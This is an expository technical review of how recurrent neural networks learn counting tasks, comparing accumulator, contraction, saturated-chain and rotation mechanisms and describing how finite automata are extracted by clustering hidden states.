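# Inferring counting algorithms from the hidden states of recurrent networks

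## Recurrent networks, counting tasks and four kinds of claim

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. An earlier symbol can affect a later output only through this vector. Researchers have trained such networks on counting problems since the 1990s, such as checking that a string has as many b's as a's. Some of the networks get every test string right. Correct answers are weak evidence that a network counts, because that is a claim about what happens inside it. Researchers usually then examine how the hidden states group, separate and move.

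### The state update and the readout

The plain recurrent network, or Elman network, computes each hidden state from the one before by a single formula, the state update:

h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)

Here x_t is the current symbol written as a vector, normally with a one in that symbol's position and zeros elsewhere. The matrix W mixes the entries of the previous state, U adds the contribution of the symbol, and b is a constant. The function f acts on each entry separately. It is usually tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. A readout turns the state into an output. In the simplest case, it multiplies the state by another matrix, y_t = V h_t, and the answer is the option with the highest score. Training sets the matrices and b, which are the same at every step of the sequence.

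A single hidden unit can count if someone sets its weights by hand. For example, suppose the unit uses ReLU with W = 1 and the bias b = 0, and U adds 1 for the symbol a and 0 for the symbol b. On the string abaab, the state is then 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, which is the number of a's so far. This example doesn't show whether training would find these weights or similar ones.

Two common variants add gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current symbol and the previous state, and then multiplies entry by entry (written ∘) into another vector. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, keeps a second vector called the cell:

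c_t = g_t ∘ c_{t-1} + i_t ∘ n_t, and h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(c_t)

The gate g_t sets how much of the old cell is kept, i_t how much of a newly computed candidate n_t is added, and o_t how much of the cell appears in h_t. When g_t and i_t are 1 and the candidate is 1 or −1, a cell entry goes up or down by exactly one. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has no separate cell and takes a weighted average instead, h_t = z_t ∘ h_{t-1} + (1 − z_t) ∘ n_t, so its entries stay between −1 and 1. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) concluded from this, in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, that with finite-precision numbers, LSTMs and ReLU networks can count without a built-in limit, while GRUs and tanh networks can count only up to some bound. The different mechanisms also produce different shapes in the space of hidden states.

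An LSTM's next step depends on both h_t and c_t. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) therefore concatenate the two and treat the result as the state. In this report, "hidden state" also means this combined vector when the network is an LSTM.

### The counting tasks

The simplest task is to report how many times a given symbol occurs in a sequence. For the symbol a in abaab, the right answer is 3. In the histogram task, the network reports, for every item in the sequence, how many times that item occurs. *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* studies this task in transformers, which have access to the whole input instead of carrying a state as a recurrent network does.

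A network may also have to track a count modulo some number, which means tracking only the remainder after dividing the count by that number. In parity tasks, that number is two. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) uses a streaming version of parity, in which the network reads zeros and ones and its target output is 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 when it is even.

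The language a^n b^n contains strings made of some number of a's followed by equally many b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. A string belongs to it if a count that rises by one on each a and falls by one on each b ends at zero, and no a comes after a b. Balanced brackets are harder because the count can switch between rising and falling any number of times. For this reason, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained small networks on balanced brackets in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*.

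In the last kind of task, the network expresses a count by repeating an output that many times. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, gave their networks 1 to 20 demonstration tokens followed by a trigger token. The network then had to emit the same number of response tokens and an end marker. No token in the data stands for a number. Grant and colleagues left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training to test whether the networks could still handle them. Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, used a related task in which the network repeats an eight-symbol sequence two, three or four times, as instructed, and then stops.

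### Automata, counters and equivalent states

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states, one of which is the starting state, and a table that gives the next state for every pair of state and symbol. Each state has an output, such as "accept" or "reject". Two states are enough to compute parity, because a 1 switches between them and a 0 leaves the state unchanged.

A counter is a variable that symbols raise or lower by fixed amounts, with no upper limit in the ideal case. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (Merrill, 2020) gives the standard formal version, a finite automaton with some number of integer counters attached. On each symbol, the machine adds a fixed integer to each counter or resets it to zero. Its next move may depend only on the symbol, the automaton's state, and whether each counter is zero. One counter is enough for a^n b^n. On aabb,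 the counter goes 1, 2, 1, 0, and the machine accepts. On aaba, the counter goes 1, 2, 1, and then the final a, because it follows a b, sends the automaton into a rejecting state and leaves the counter at 1.

Comparing machines built so differently requires a definition of "same state" that does not depend on how a machine stores information. Two states are equivalent if every possible continuation of the input gives the same outputs from both. When the task is to report the number of a's, the states after aba and aab are equivalent because the order of the letters does not affect any later output. The state after aa is equivalent to the starting state if the task is to report the parity of a's, but not if it is to report the full count. Because equivalence depends only on outputs, two hidden vectors can be equivalent even if they are far apart. The automaton that van Rossem and Saxe extracted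 from one trained parity network had far more than the two states the task needs, and merging the equivalent states reduced it to two.

Equivalence also shows why no finite automaton can recognize a^n b^n for unbounded n. If i and j are different, adding i b's after i a's gives a valid string, but adding i b's after j a's gives an invalid one. The states reached after i a's and after j a's are therefore not equivalent, and the machine has to keep them separate. This holds for every pair of different i and j, so the machine would need infinitely many states.

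### What correct answers leave open

The argument fails once the count has a known maximum. An automaton with N + 1 states, one for each value, can report a count between 0 and N. For a^n b^n with n at most N, the smallest automaton has 2N + 2 states: N + 1 for the number of a's so far, N for the number of b's still due after the first b, and one for rejection. Weiss and colleagues trained on a^n b^n with n up to 100. A table of 202 states gives the correct answer for every one of those strings without representing 57 as one more than 56.

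Van Rossem and Saxe trained networks on all strings of zeros and ones up to length ten (2,047 if the empty string is included). A tree with a separate node for each string, and the right answer stored at each node, is a cruder machine, but it also classifies all of these strings correctly. So do the two-state automaton and a counter that keeps the full number of ones and reports whether it is odd. The networks first fitted the training strings with such a tree. At about the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until the automaton was finite. With too little data or too large initial weights, too few states merged, and the network performed at chance on strings of length 100 despite making no errors on its training set.

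He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, prove a general version. Suppose a learner's answers depend on a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, such as a count. Then for any training length, there is a second learner that behaves identically on every input up to that length but differs on some longer input. The short proof constructs the second learner by changing the first learner's answers only at values of that quantity that no training string reaches.

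Longer test strings can reveal failures that strings of the training lengths miss. In the bracket experiments of Suzgun and colleagues, GRUs and LSTMs trained on strings of 2 to 50 symbols both had a median accuracy of 100% on new strings of the same lengths. On strings of 52 to 100 symbols, the LSTMs' median stayed at 100%, while the GRUs' fell to about 84%. But a network that passes a longer test can still fail on even longer strings. The LSTM of Weiss and colleagues was right on a^n b^n up to n = 256, well past its training range, but then began to reject a^n b^n and accept strings with one b too many, because it counted up and down by slightly different amounts.

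There is a theorem that looks like a way out. If two finite automata with m and n states agree on every string of length up to m + n − 2, they agree on all strings. To apply it one needs a bound on the number of states in the network, and a useful bound is just what the outputs do not supply. (A useless one is always available: a state of d numbers at 32 bits each can take at most 2^{32d} values, so every network on a real computer is, strictly, a finite automaton. To call one a counter is to say that a single rule, such as "add one", describes its state update over a wide range of values.)

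Even agreement at every length would not show which algorithm a network uses. Grant and colleagues compare two programs for their matching task. One raises a single count during the demonstration and lowers it during the response, stopping at zero. The other raises two separate counts and stops when they are equal. The two programs always produce the same outputs, so we have to examine a network's hidden states to tell which one it resembles.

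### Four claims about one string

"The network counts" can mean at least four things about what happens inside the network, and they need different evidence. Suppose the task is to report the number of a's in a string, and the network correctly answers 3 for abaab.

1. The count can be decoded. A researcher records the five hidden states along the string, and a probe, which is a classifier or regression trained on states from other strings, gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 3.
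2. The state updates as a count should. After aba the state stands for 2; the next a takes it to a state for 3, and the final b leaves it at 3. The same continuation has the same effect after aab and baa, which reach 2 in another order.
3. The network uses that part of the state to produce its output. If a researcher replaces the part that carries the count after aba with the same part from a run on aaaa, and the network then reads the remaining ab, it should answer 5.
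4. The account covers the whole computation. It starts from the weights and explains why they yield 3 on this string, what the rest of the hidden state contributes, and on which other strings the network will go wrong.

If each claim is read as adding to the ones above it, it can be false while those are true. For example, a network of five units might only store the last five symbols, with 1 for a and 0 for b, and shift them along by one place at each step. On strings of up to five symbols, the sum of its entries equals the number of a's, so a probe decodes the count without error. The sum also rises at each a and stays the same at each b. This can fail at the sixth symbol. The sum is 3 after both abaab and baaba, but a further a raises it to 4 only after baaba. After abaab, the oldest a drops out as the new one enters, so the sum stays at 3. The probe had found a record of recent symbols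 from which a count can be worked out, and no test on strings of five symbols or fewer would have shown this.

A network can also contain a correctly updated count that does not affect its output. If we attach the one-unit ReLU counter from above to any network, with zero weights from it to the other units and to the readout, a probe will find the count and the counter will update it correctly, but the output will not depend on it. Cases in trained networks are less clear-cut. In an LSTM with 20 units, Grant and colleagues found two units whose activity closely followed the count. They moved the values of both units from one run into another, an interchange intervention, and the network behaved as the transferred count predicted in only 39.9% of trials, with no regular pattern in the errors. These two units evidently did not carry the whole count that the network relied on.

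Dräger's intervention on tanh networks succeeded but left open how the networks count. At the boundary between two copies of the sequence, he shifted the hidden state towards the states with one fewer copy to go. The otherwise unchanged networks then stopped one copy early, and the whole shortened output was correct in 94.4% of new sequences. This is good evidence that the state at that point determines when the network stops. But the shift acts on the complete hidden state, so it does not isolate a variable for the copies remaining. Two descriptions also fit the measured states equally well: a position within the copy together with the number of copies left, or a single countdown of all the remaining steps.

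### Why the networks are small

Most of this work uses networks smaller than anyone would deploy. Suzgun and colleagues gave their bracket networks at most eight hidden units, to keep them from memorising the training set and to make their behaviour easy to inspect. They found that a single LSTM unit was practically sufficient for plain brackets. In a plain network with three units and a two-symbol alphabet, the state update has 18 adjustable numbers: nine in W, six in U and three in b. Small size makes memorising harder but does not rule it out, because a hidden state of three real numbers can easily represent the few dozen distinct points that short strings require.

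The task also supplies a ground truth, which we lack for a language model reading a newspaper. For every prefix of every string, we know the correct count, or the state that a correct automaton would be in. Muškardin and colleagues run each trained network and a known minimal automaton on the same strings, and label every hidden vector with the corresponding automaton state. These labels show what the task requires at each point, but whether the network's own states are divided in the same way has to be tested.

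For short strings, a researcher can answer this question without sampling. A two-symbol alphabet gives 63 strings of length five or less, counting the empty one, so there are at most 63 distinct hidden states. The researcher can compute them all, label each with the correct count, and check every transition between them.

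## Ways a recurrent network can count, and the geometry each produces

A recurrent network might count by adding a fixed step for each symbol, shrinking and stretching a distance, moving along a chain of saturated states, or rotating. In their ideal forms, these four mechanisms produce quite different patterns of hidden states, and they fail on long strings in different ways.

### Adding a fixed step

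The one-unit ReLU counter described earlier is an exact accumulator, so its states for counts 0, 1, 2 and so on are equally spaced along a line. To count brackets, a network must also decrease its state when a bracket closes. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2023) works out which weights allow this in a single linear unit, the simplest possible network.

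Let w be the unit's recurrent weight, p the total amount that an opening bracket adds (input weight plus bias), and q the amount that a closing bracket adds. The state starts at 0 and follows

h_t = w h_{t-1} + p on "(", and h_t = w h_{t-1} + q on ")"

The unit should end at exactly 0 when the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and at any nonzero value otherwise. Order is irrelevant, so ")(" counts as balanced. A single linear unit could not enforce order, because it would have to treat negative values differently from positive ones. The theorem is that the unit gets every string right if and only if w = 1 and p/q = −1.

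A few short strings show that the conditions are necessary. The state after "(" is p and the state after ")" is q, so neither can be 0. The state after "()" is wp + q, which must be 0, so q = −wp. Since q is not 0, w is not 0 either. The state after "(())" is wp(w² − 1), which must also be 0, so w is 1 or −1. But w = −1 fails on "((", since the state there is p(1 + w) = 0. Hence w = 1 and q = −p. (The published proof also uses "()()", which is redundant because "()" already returns the state to zero.) Conversely, with these weights the state after n opening and m closing brackets, in any order, is (n − m)p.

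Both conditions are exact equalities, and nothing in particular makes gradient training satisfy either one. Suppose w = 1 and p = 1, but q = −0.99. Each pair of brackets then adds an error of 0.01, so the state is off by 0.5 after 50 pairs. Now suppose the steps are exactly 1 and −1 but w = 0.99. After n opening brackets followed by n closing ones, the state is −(1 − w^n)²/(1 − w), which for small n is close to −n²/100. It is −0.04 for n = 2, −0.91 for n = 10 and about −40 for n = 100. With w = 1.01, the error at n = 100 is about +291. A wrong recurrent weight also makes the state depend on the order of the brackets, even when the count should be the same. With w = 0.99, ten copies of "()" leave the state at −0.09, while ten opening brackets followed by ten closing ones leave it at −0.91.

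El-Naggar and colleagues then trained such units on strings of 2, 4 or 8 brackets, with ten runs for each setting. The trained weights did not meet the conditions, though they came closer as the training strings got longer. In one task the unit had to say whether a string had more opening brackets, more closing brackets or equally many. Units without a bias that trained on 8 brackets were always right at that length, but averaged 94.4% on strings of 20 brackets and 85.7% on strings of 50. At 50 brackets, the worst run scored 66.7% and the best 100%. So training can bring the weights close enough to the conditions to classify strings of 50 correctly, even when they don't meet the conditions exactly.

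An exact accumulator can have states that form a grid rather than a line. Weiss and colleagues describe a ReLU counter in which one unit counts increments, another counts decrements, and a readout checks whether their difference is zero. On aabb, the network passes through (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 2). Points such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) all represent a difference of zero, so states with the same difference can be arbitrarily far apart.

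Networks with squashing functions can approximate an accumulator over a limited range. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) reports an example in a GRU trained on a toy sentiment task. The GRU's state space contained a curve of points that the state update hardly moved. Near each point, the update multiplied small displacements along one direction by a factor very close to 1, so the condition w = 1 held approximately, and only along that curve.

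### How LSTM cells count

In an LSTM, the gate g_t takes the place of w. The settings given earlier move a cell entry up or down by one. The network can also ignore a symbol by setting g_t to 1 and i_t to 0, or reset the counter by setting both gates to 0. All these values are at the ends of the gates' and the candidate's ranges. Weiss and colleagues argue that this makes the counter relatively easy to reach and keep in training, because large weights of the right sign are enough. A GRU would have to hold its gates at precise intermediate values. The GRU they trained on a^n b^n had no clear counting entries, and from n = 39, well inside its training range, it accepted strings with one b too many.

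However, a gate never quite reaches 1, because it is computed with the logistic function, which gives 0.993 for an input of 5 and 0.99995 for an input of 10. If everything else is exact, the formula for a wrong recurrent weight puts the cell off by half a step at n = 9 for the first gate value and at n = 106 for the second. This is why an LSTM can look like a perfect counter over its training range and still drift on longer strings. When Weiss and colleagues ran their LSTM on 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's, the plotted cell value still clearly rose and fell like a counter, but the network misclassified the string.

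LSTMs can also keep several counters at once. Suzgun and colleagues trained LSTMs with eight units on strings that interleave six kinds of brackets. In the network they plotted, six of the eight cell entries rose and fell with the nesting depths of the six kinds. In some cases they also found units that counted the length of the string, which the task does not require.

The readout receives the cell value only through the tanh in h_t, which flattens quickly. For cell values 0, 1, 2 and 5, the tanh gives 0, 0.76, 0.96 and 0.9999, and from 10 upwards 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. If the cell counts in steps of one, the readout can therefore easily distinguish zero from other counts, as a^n b^n requires, but it cannot distinguish 10 from 11. The values of c_t are evenly spaced, while the values of h_t cluster near 1.

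In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) attribute failures on longer strings to this saturation and to gates that gradually erase the count. They trained LSTMs on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths 41 to 500. For a^n b^n c^n, the mean accuracy over ten runs was 99.3% when the invalid strings were random, but 74.4% when they were near misses, such as strings with one a too few and one b too many. LSTMs whose recurrent weights stayed at their random starting values, with only the readout trained, averaged 74.5% on the near misses. The best fully trained network reached 87.5%. The experiment does not separate saturation from other causes, but the drop in accuracy on near misses is a good reason to distrust high scores on counting tasks whose negative examples are easy.

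Rounding is a smaller problem for the accumulator. A 32-bit floating-point number can hold every whole number up to 16,777,216, at which point adding 1 no longer changes it. Such limits also explain an apparent contradiction in the theory. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that finite-precision ReLU networks are exactly as powerful as finite automata, whereas Weiss and colleagues say they can count without bound. If every entry has a fixed number of bits, the automaton result must be right, for the reason given earlier. Weiss and colleagues in effect let the counter grow for as long as the string does. *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (2020) follows the same convention when it ranks LSTMs above finite automata in power and GRUs equal to them.

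### Shrinking and stretching a distance

A fixed point is a hidden state that the state update leaves unchanged under a given input. Suppose that each a halves the distance between the state and some fixed point, that each b doubles it, and that the distance starts at 1. On aaabbb the distance is then

0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1

The distance is 0.5^n after n a's and returns to 1 after exactly n b's, so a readout that checks whether it exceeds 0.75 can detect when the string is complete. No part of the state rises by a fixed amount, but the logarithm of the distance falls by one unit at each a and rises by one at each b. In that sense the network runs the accumulator's algorithm with a different encoding of the count. Its weights must make the shrinking and stretching factors multiply to 1, just as an accumulator's weights must make its two steps add to 0.

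In state space, by contrast, the gaps between successive counts shrink as the count rises. Counts 1 and 2 are 0.25 apart, while counts 10 and 11, at distances of about 0.00098 and 0.00049 from the fixed point, are only about 0.0005 apart. The higher counts lie so close to the fixed point that a plot on a linear scale shows them as a single dot.

In *Learning to count without a counter*, Wiles and Elman (1995) were looking for an accumulator in trained networks when they found a mechanism of this kind. Their networks had two input, two hidden and two output units, and had to predict the next symbol in a stream of a^n b^n strings. The timing of the first b is unpredictable, but after it the network should predict b until the number of b's matches the number of a's, and then predict the a that begins the next string. The training set had 356 strings with n up to 11 (12 according to the abstract).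 Most were short, with 129 at n = 1 and only 7 at n = 11.

After two million symbols of training, four of the 20 networks had generalised to n = 12 and one to n = 18, while the rest simply predicted a repeat of the current symbol. After three million, no network was right beyond n = 11, and those that had generalised earlier had lost the solution. Wiles and Elman analysed a network that reached n = 18 (21 according to their discussion) and extended its generalisation to n = 85 by adjusting its recurrent weights by hand.

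Both hidden units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected one of them to rise or fall steadily with the number of a's. During the a's, one unit oscillated around a fixed point in ever smaller swings, and during the b's, the other swung outwards from a different fixed point until it crossed the readout's threshold. They compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999) analysed such networks with dynamical systems theory in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*. Wiles, Blair and Bodén give the numbers for one of them in *Representation Beyond Finite States*. With the two hidden units as coordinates, the a's move the state towards a fixed point at (0.44, 0.03). The first b moves it close to another fixed point at (0.05, 0.41), and further b's move it away from there. Near a fixed point, the state update is approximately linear,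 and its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks displacements along particular directions. The largest eigenvalue in absolute value was −0.775 for a and −1.36 for b. The minus signs make the state oscillate around each fixed point, and the product of the two eigenvalues, 1.054, is close to the ideal value of 1.

Some networks count without oscillating. Their eigenvalues are positive, so the state stays on one side of the fixed point. According to Wiles and colleagues, these networks typically generalise less well. The halving example suggests one reason. If the factors are −0.5 and −2, the signed displacement on aaabbb, starting from 1, is −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, 0.25, −0.5, 1. The second-to-last value is on the other side of the fixed point, so the readout only has to separate 1 from 0.25, rather than from 0.5. In general, the tolerance for error is the square of the stretching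 factor, which for the measured network is 1.36² = 1.85. Each additional pair multiplies the final displacement by about 1.054, so if the linear approximation held throughout, this tolerance would last for roughly a dozen pairs, which is about the number in the longest training strings.

Bodén, Wiles and colleagues (1999), in *Learning to predict a context-free language*, trained many networks of the same size on n up to 10, with different learning settings. They examined about 200 that were correct up to n = 12. All of them used the oscillating solution, and their versions of it were essentially the same apart from relabelled units and flipped signs. About 60% of runs succeeded with the best settings and around 20% on average.

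The shrinking and stretching factors also explain why training so often finds the solution and then loses it. The gap between counts 10 and 11 is 0.0005 with a shrinking factor of 0.5, but 0.035 with a factor of 0.9, about seventy times as large. To count far, the network therefore needs one unit with a factor just inside −1 and another with a factor just outside it. Good solutions lie close to the boundary at −1, where the behaviour changes abruptly from shrinking to stretching. Bodén and colleagues found that the error gradient is steep and irregular there, and a single large weight change can make the network lose the solution. A search that accepts new weights only if they improve the network's predictions avoids this problem. Wiles and colleagues report that a network trained this way reached n = 49, at one point jumping there directly from n = 42.

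Stretching and shrinking can happen at the same time. In networks with two hidden units trained on a^n b^n c^n, researchers found that during the b's the state moves away from a fixed point along one direction, which counts down the a's, and approaches it along another, which prepares the count for the c's. Rodriguez and Wiles (1997), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, and Rodríguez (2001), in *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, report networks that also copy and store counts.

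Numerical precision sets a hard limit on how high a network can count this way. Near a fixed point at 0.44, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 3 × 10^-8 apart, so if each a halves the distance to the fixed point, the states for successive counts become identical after roughly 25 a's. Weiss and colleagues note that a well-known theoretical construction, which divides by four at every step, uses up 32-bit precision after about 15 steps. Noise causes errors sooner, starting with the largest counts, where the gaps between states are smallest. Mistakes therefore become gradually more likely as strings get longer.

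The count must be recoverable from the hidden state of these networks, at least as far as they answer correctly. If the states after 5 and after 6 a's were the same, a network could not go on to predict different numbers of b's. Wiles and Elman thought the networks had no counter. They wrote that during the b's the internal state shows how many more are due, but that it does not reveal the current count, which seems too strong. By 1999 Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman were describing the same kind of solution as "building counters in phase space". The 1995 result does rule out the assumption that a counting network must contain a unit that rises with the count.

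This mechanism also overlaps with the accumulator, because an accumulator that adds 1 at each a but has w = 0.99 is a contraction towards a fixed point at 100.

### A chain of saturated states

A network can also give each count its own well-separated state and move from one to the next, much as a finite automaton does. A small network built by hand shows how. It has three units with logistic outputs, and unit k should be on (close to 1) when the count is at least k. Let x be 1 for the symbol a and 0 for b. Unit k computes

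new h_k = σ(20 (h_{k-1} + 2h_k + x − 1.5))

where σ is the logistic function and h_0 stands for a constant 1. A unit that is on keeps itself on through the term 2h_k. A unit that is off switches on only if the unit before it is on and the symbol is a. On abaab the states are, to within 0.0001,

(1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

(The more obvious code, with only one unit on at a time, is impossible with a plain update of this kind. An a would have to switch unit k on when the count is k − 1 and off when the count is k, but the symbol can only add the same amount in both cases.)

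The large weights push every unit to one end of its range, so the chain corrects small errors, which the accumulator and the contraction do not. If an error moves an entry from 0 to 0.1 while the unit before it is on, the next b brings it back to about 0.0025. Dave and colleagues give the general condition for a single tanh unit that feeds back to itself. If its self-weight is large enough and its bias lies in the right range, it has three fixed points. The two outer ones attract nearby states, so the unit can hold either of two values indefinitely.

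The chain produces N + 1 tight, separate clusters in state space, one for each count from 0 to N. With the code above, the clusters for counts j and k are √|j − k| apart, so the path turns a right angle at every step. The sum of the entries still equals the count, so the chain looks exactly like an accumulator when its states are projected onto the all-ones direction.

The difference appears at the next a, when the network above stays at (1, 1, 1), so every count above 3 comes out as 3. A longer range needs more units or a denser code. Binary is the densest, but Weiss and colleagues prove that a plain squashing network cannot implement a binary counter.

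Wiles and colleagues use generalisation to longer strings as evidence of how a trained network counts. A network with a separate state for each count in its training strings would have no states left for longer ones, so a network that trains on n up to 11 and succeeds at 18 is probably not using a chain of such states. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since training could leave spare states. They also note that an automaton with 100 states would describe the network that reached n = 49, but that two fixed points with matching factors describe it more simply and explain why it generalises.

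### Rotation

A recurrent network can count modulo m with two units by starting at (1, 0) and rotating the state by 360/m degrees at each target symbol. For m = 4, the state moves through (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0), then repeats. The states are the corners of a regular polygon with m sides, and all counts with the same remainder share a corner.

For m = 2 a single unit is enough, because rotating by 180 degrees flips a sign. The bracket theorem excluded this case. With w = −1 and p = 1, a linear unit reading opening brackets takes the values 1, 0, 1, 0, which track parity but can't be used to match brackets.

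A plain linear update has trouble when the network must ignore some symbols, because it applies the same recurrent weight whatever the symbol and changes only the constant it adds. To swap two states on reading a 1, a single unit needs w = −1, but to keep both states in place on reading a 0 it needs w = 1. So a linear unit with w = −1 can track whether the length of a string is odd, but not whether the number of ones is odd. One solution is to use a separate recurrent matrix for each symbol, with a rotation for the symbol being counted and the identity for the rest. The second-order networks that Dave and colleagues compare with LSTMs have the weights to do this.

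A nonlinear network can compute parity without any rotation. Suppose two ReLU units, u and v, start at 0. At each step, the network calculates s = u − 2v from their old values and combines it with the input bit x to get the new values, u = ReLU(s + x) and v = ReLU(s + x − 1). With these updates, u − 2v is 1 after an odd number of ones and 0 after an even number. On 1101 the states are (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), so (2, 1) and (0, 0) both represent an even count. The network implements the two-state parity automaton exactly, but a plot of its states shows three points and no circle.

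A rotation can count for any number of steps while the state stays in a bounded region, but it doesn't correct errors. If each target symbol rotates the state by 89 degrees instead of 90, the state lags by 45 degrees after 45 target symbols and sits midway between two corners. If each step also shrinks the radius by 1%, the radius falls to 37% of its initial value after 100 steps. Saturating units could pull the state back to the nearest corner at each step, producing a chain whose last state leads back to its first.

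Small angles can also make a circle hard to recognize. With m = 100 and strings that contain at most 20 target symbols, the states are equally spaced along a fifth of a circle. They form a gently curved line, and only longer strings would show that it closes.

### What each mechanism predicts

The predictions below are for the ideal form of each mechanism. Over a short range of counts, different mechanisms can be hard to tell apart. For example, in a contraction with a factor of 0.95, the fifth gap is still 81% as wide as the first, so the states for counts 0 to 5 look almost evenly spaced. Counts are "linearly separable", in the usual sense, if the highest of several linear scores picks out the right count.

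| Mechanism | Spacing of the states | Linear separability | Beyond the training lengths | Sensitivity to numerical precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accumulator | Equal steps along a line, or a grid if separate units count up and down | All counts separable, with equal margins | Correct until small errors in the weights add up to about half a step | Low for rounding (whole numbers are exact up to 16,777,216 in 32 bits), high for the recurrent weight |
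| Contraction and expansion | Gaps shrink by a constant factor, and high counts crowd at a fixed point | Separable in principle, with margins that shrink at every count | Correct somewhat past the training range, then increasingly unreliable | High: with a factor of 0.5, every further count costs one bit |
| Saturated chain | One tight cluster per count, well apart from the others | All counts up to the maximum separable, with wide margins | Abrupt failure once the count passes the last state | Low: saturation corrects small errors |
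| Rotation | m equally spaced points on a circle | Remainders separable, full counts not | Correct remainder until errors in the angle reach half a gap | Low for rounding, high for the angle and radius unless saturation corrects them |

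## Clustering hidden states and reading off an automaton

A chain of saturated states produces one tight cluster per count, and a network that tracks a remainder can also have a few tight clusters. If all the hidden states in a cluster behave alike, a researcher can list the clusters and the moves between them as a readable finite automaton. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026), Giles and colleagues introduced this method in 1991 and 1992, using networks trained on small artificial languages.

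### From hidden states to a transition table

The two-unit ReLU network for parity described earlier is small enough to work through by hand. The researcher runs it on many strings of zeros and ones and stores the hidden state and output after every symbol. The network has only three hidden states, so clustering is trivial. For each stored state, the researcher then records the next symbol and the cluster of the state that follows.

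| Cluster | Output | Next cluster on 0 | Next cluster on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0, 0) | even | A | B |
| B = (1, 0) | odd | B | C |
| C = (2, 1) | even | A | B |

This table is an automaton with A as its starting state, but it has one more state than parity needs. A and C have the same output and the same successors, so any continuation produces the same outputs from either state. Merging them gives the two-state parity automaton. For larger tables, researchers use Hopcroft's algorithm, which starts with one group of states per output and splits a group whenever two of its members move to different groups on the same symbol. When no more splits are possible, the groups are the states of the smallest equivalent automaton.

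The last step is to run the automaton and the network on new strings and count how often they agree. This measures how well the automaton describes the network, not how well it solves the task, so a faithful automaton extracted from a faulty network should make the same mistakes as the network.

In most trained networks, the hidden states in a cluster are similar but not identical, so the table can contain conflicts, where some members of a cluster move to one cluster and some to another on the same symbol. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) uses a k-means baseline in which a majority vote decides both the transitions and whether a cluster accepts. Muškardin and colleagues mark a cluster as accepting if the network accepts at least one of its members. Ginn and colleagues start from the most common transition, but if several conflicting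 ones each occur often enough, they train a classifier to split the cluster.

The choice of strings also matters, because a transition that never occurs in the sample will be missing from the table. Ginn and colleagues therefore add artificial strings to their training data when they collect hidden states. Without the artificial strings, the extracted machines lost up to 8 percentage points of accuracy on some tasks.

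### How the clustering methods differ

With k-means, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the mean of its points. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It returns k clusters whether or not the points form groups, and the boundaries between clusters are flat.

A researcher may need more clusters than there are states in the smallest automaton for the task. The smallest automaton for parity has two states, but k = 2 fails on the parity network. On random bits, the network spends about a quarter of its time in A, half in B and a quarter in C. The distance from A to B is 1, while A and C are √5 apart. The best split into two clusters therefore puts A and B together and leaves C alone, which mixes even counts with odd ones. With k = 3, the clusters are correct.

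DBSCAN finds clusters without the researcher choosing their number in advance. The researcher instead sets a radius ε and a minimum number of neighbours. A point with enough neighbours within ε counts as part of a dense region, and the algorithm joins dense points within ε of each other. Clusters can therefore have any shape, and isolated points belong to none. OPTICS is a variant that is less sensitive to the choice of radius.

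Mean shift finds peaks in the density of points. Starting from each point, it repeatedly moves to the mean of all points within a certain distance, called the bandwidth, until the position stops changing. Points that lead to the same peak form a cluster. A smaller bandwidth gives more peaks and so more clusters.

All of these methods also depend on how the researcher measures distance. In the combined state of an LSTM, the entries of h_t stay between −1 and 1, while a cell entry that counts may reach 15. Unless the researcher rescales the entries, the counting entry dominates the Euclidean distance. Ginn and colleagues standardise the entries before applying k-means. They also tried DBSCAN and OPTICS but found no clear benefit.

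Van Rossem and Saxe used a simpler rule for their parity networks, treating two hidden states as one if they were within a small distance of each other. In their experiment, 103,460 pairs of states merged during training, and the two states in every merged pair required the same outputs on all later inputs. Closeness was therefore a reliable sign of equivalence there, but many equivalent pairs stayed apart.

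### Networks with almost binary states

The choice of clustering algorithm matters less if training has already made the states discrete. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), Oliva and Lago-Fernández achieved this by adding noise during training. Their networks had 20 tanh units, and the noise in each unit's input was proportional to the unit's previous value. Such noise changes a unit's output a lot in the steep middle of the tanh curve, but very little near −1 and 1, where the curve is flat. Training therefore pushed the units the network needed towards −1 or 1. A penalty on large weights kept the others close to zero, where they received almost no noise.

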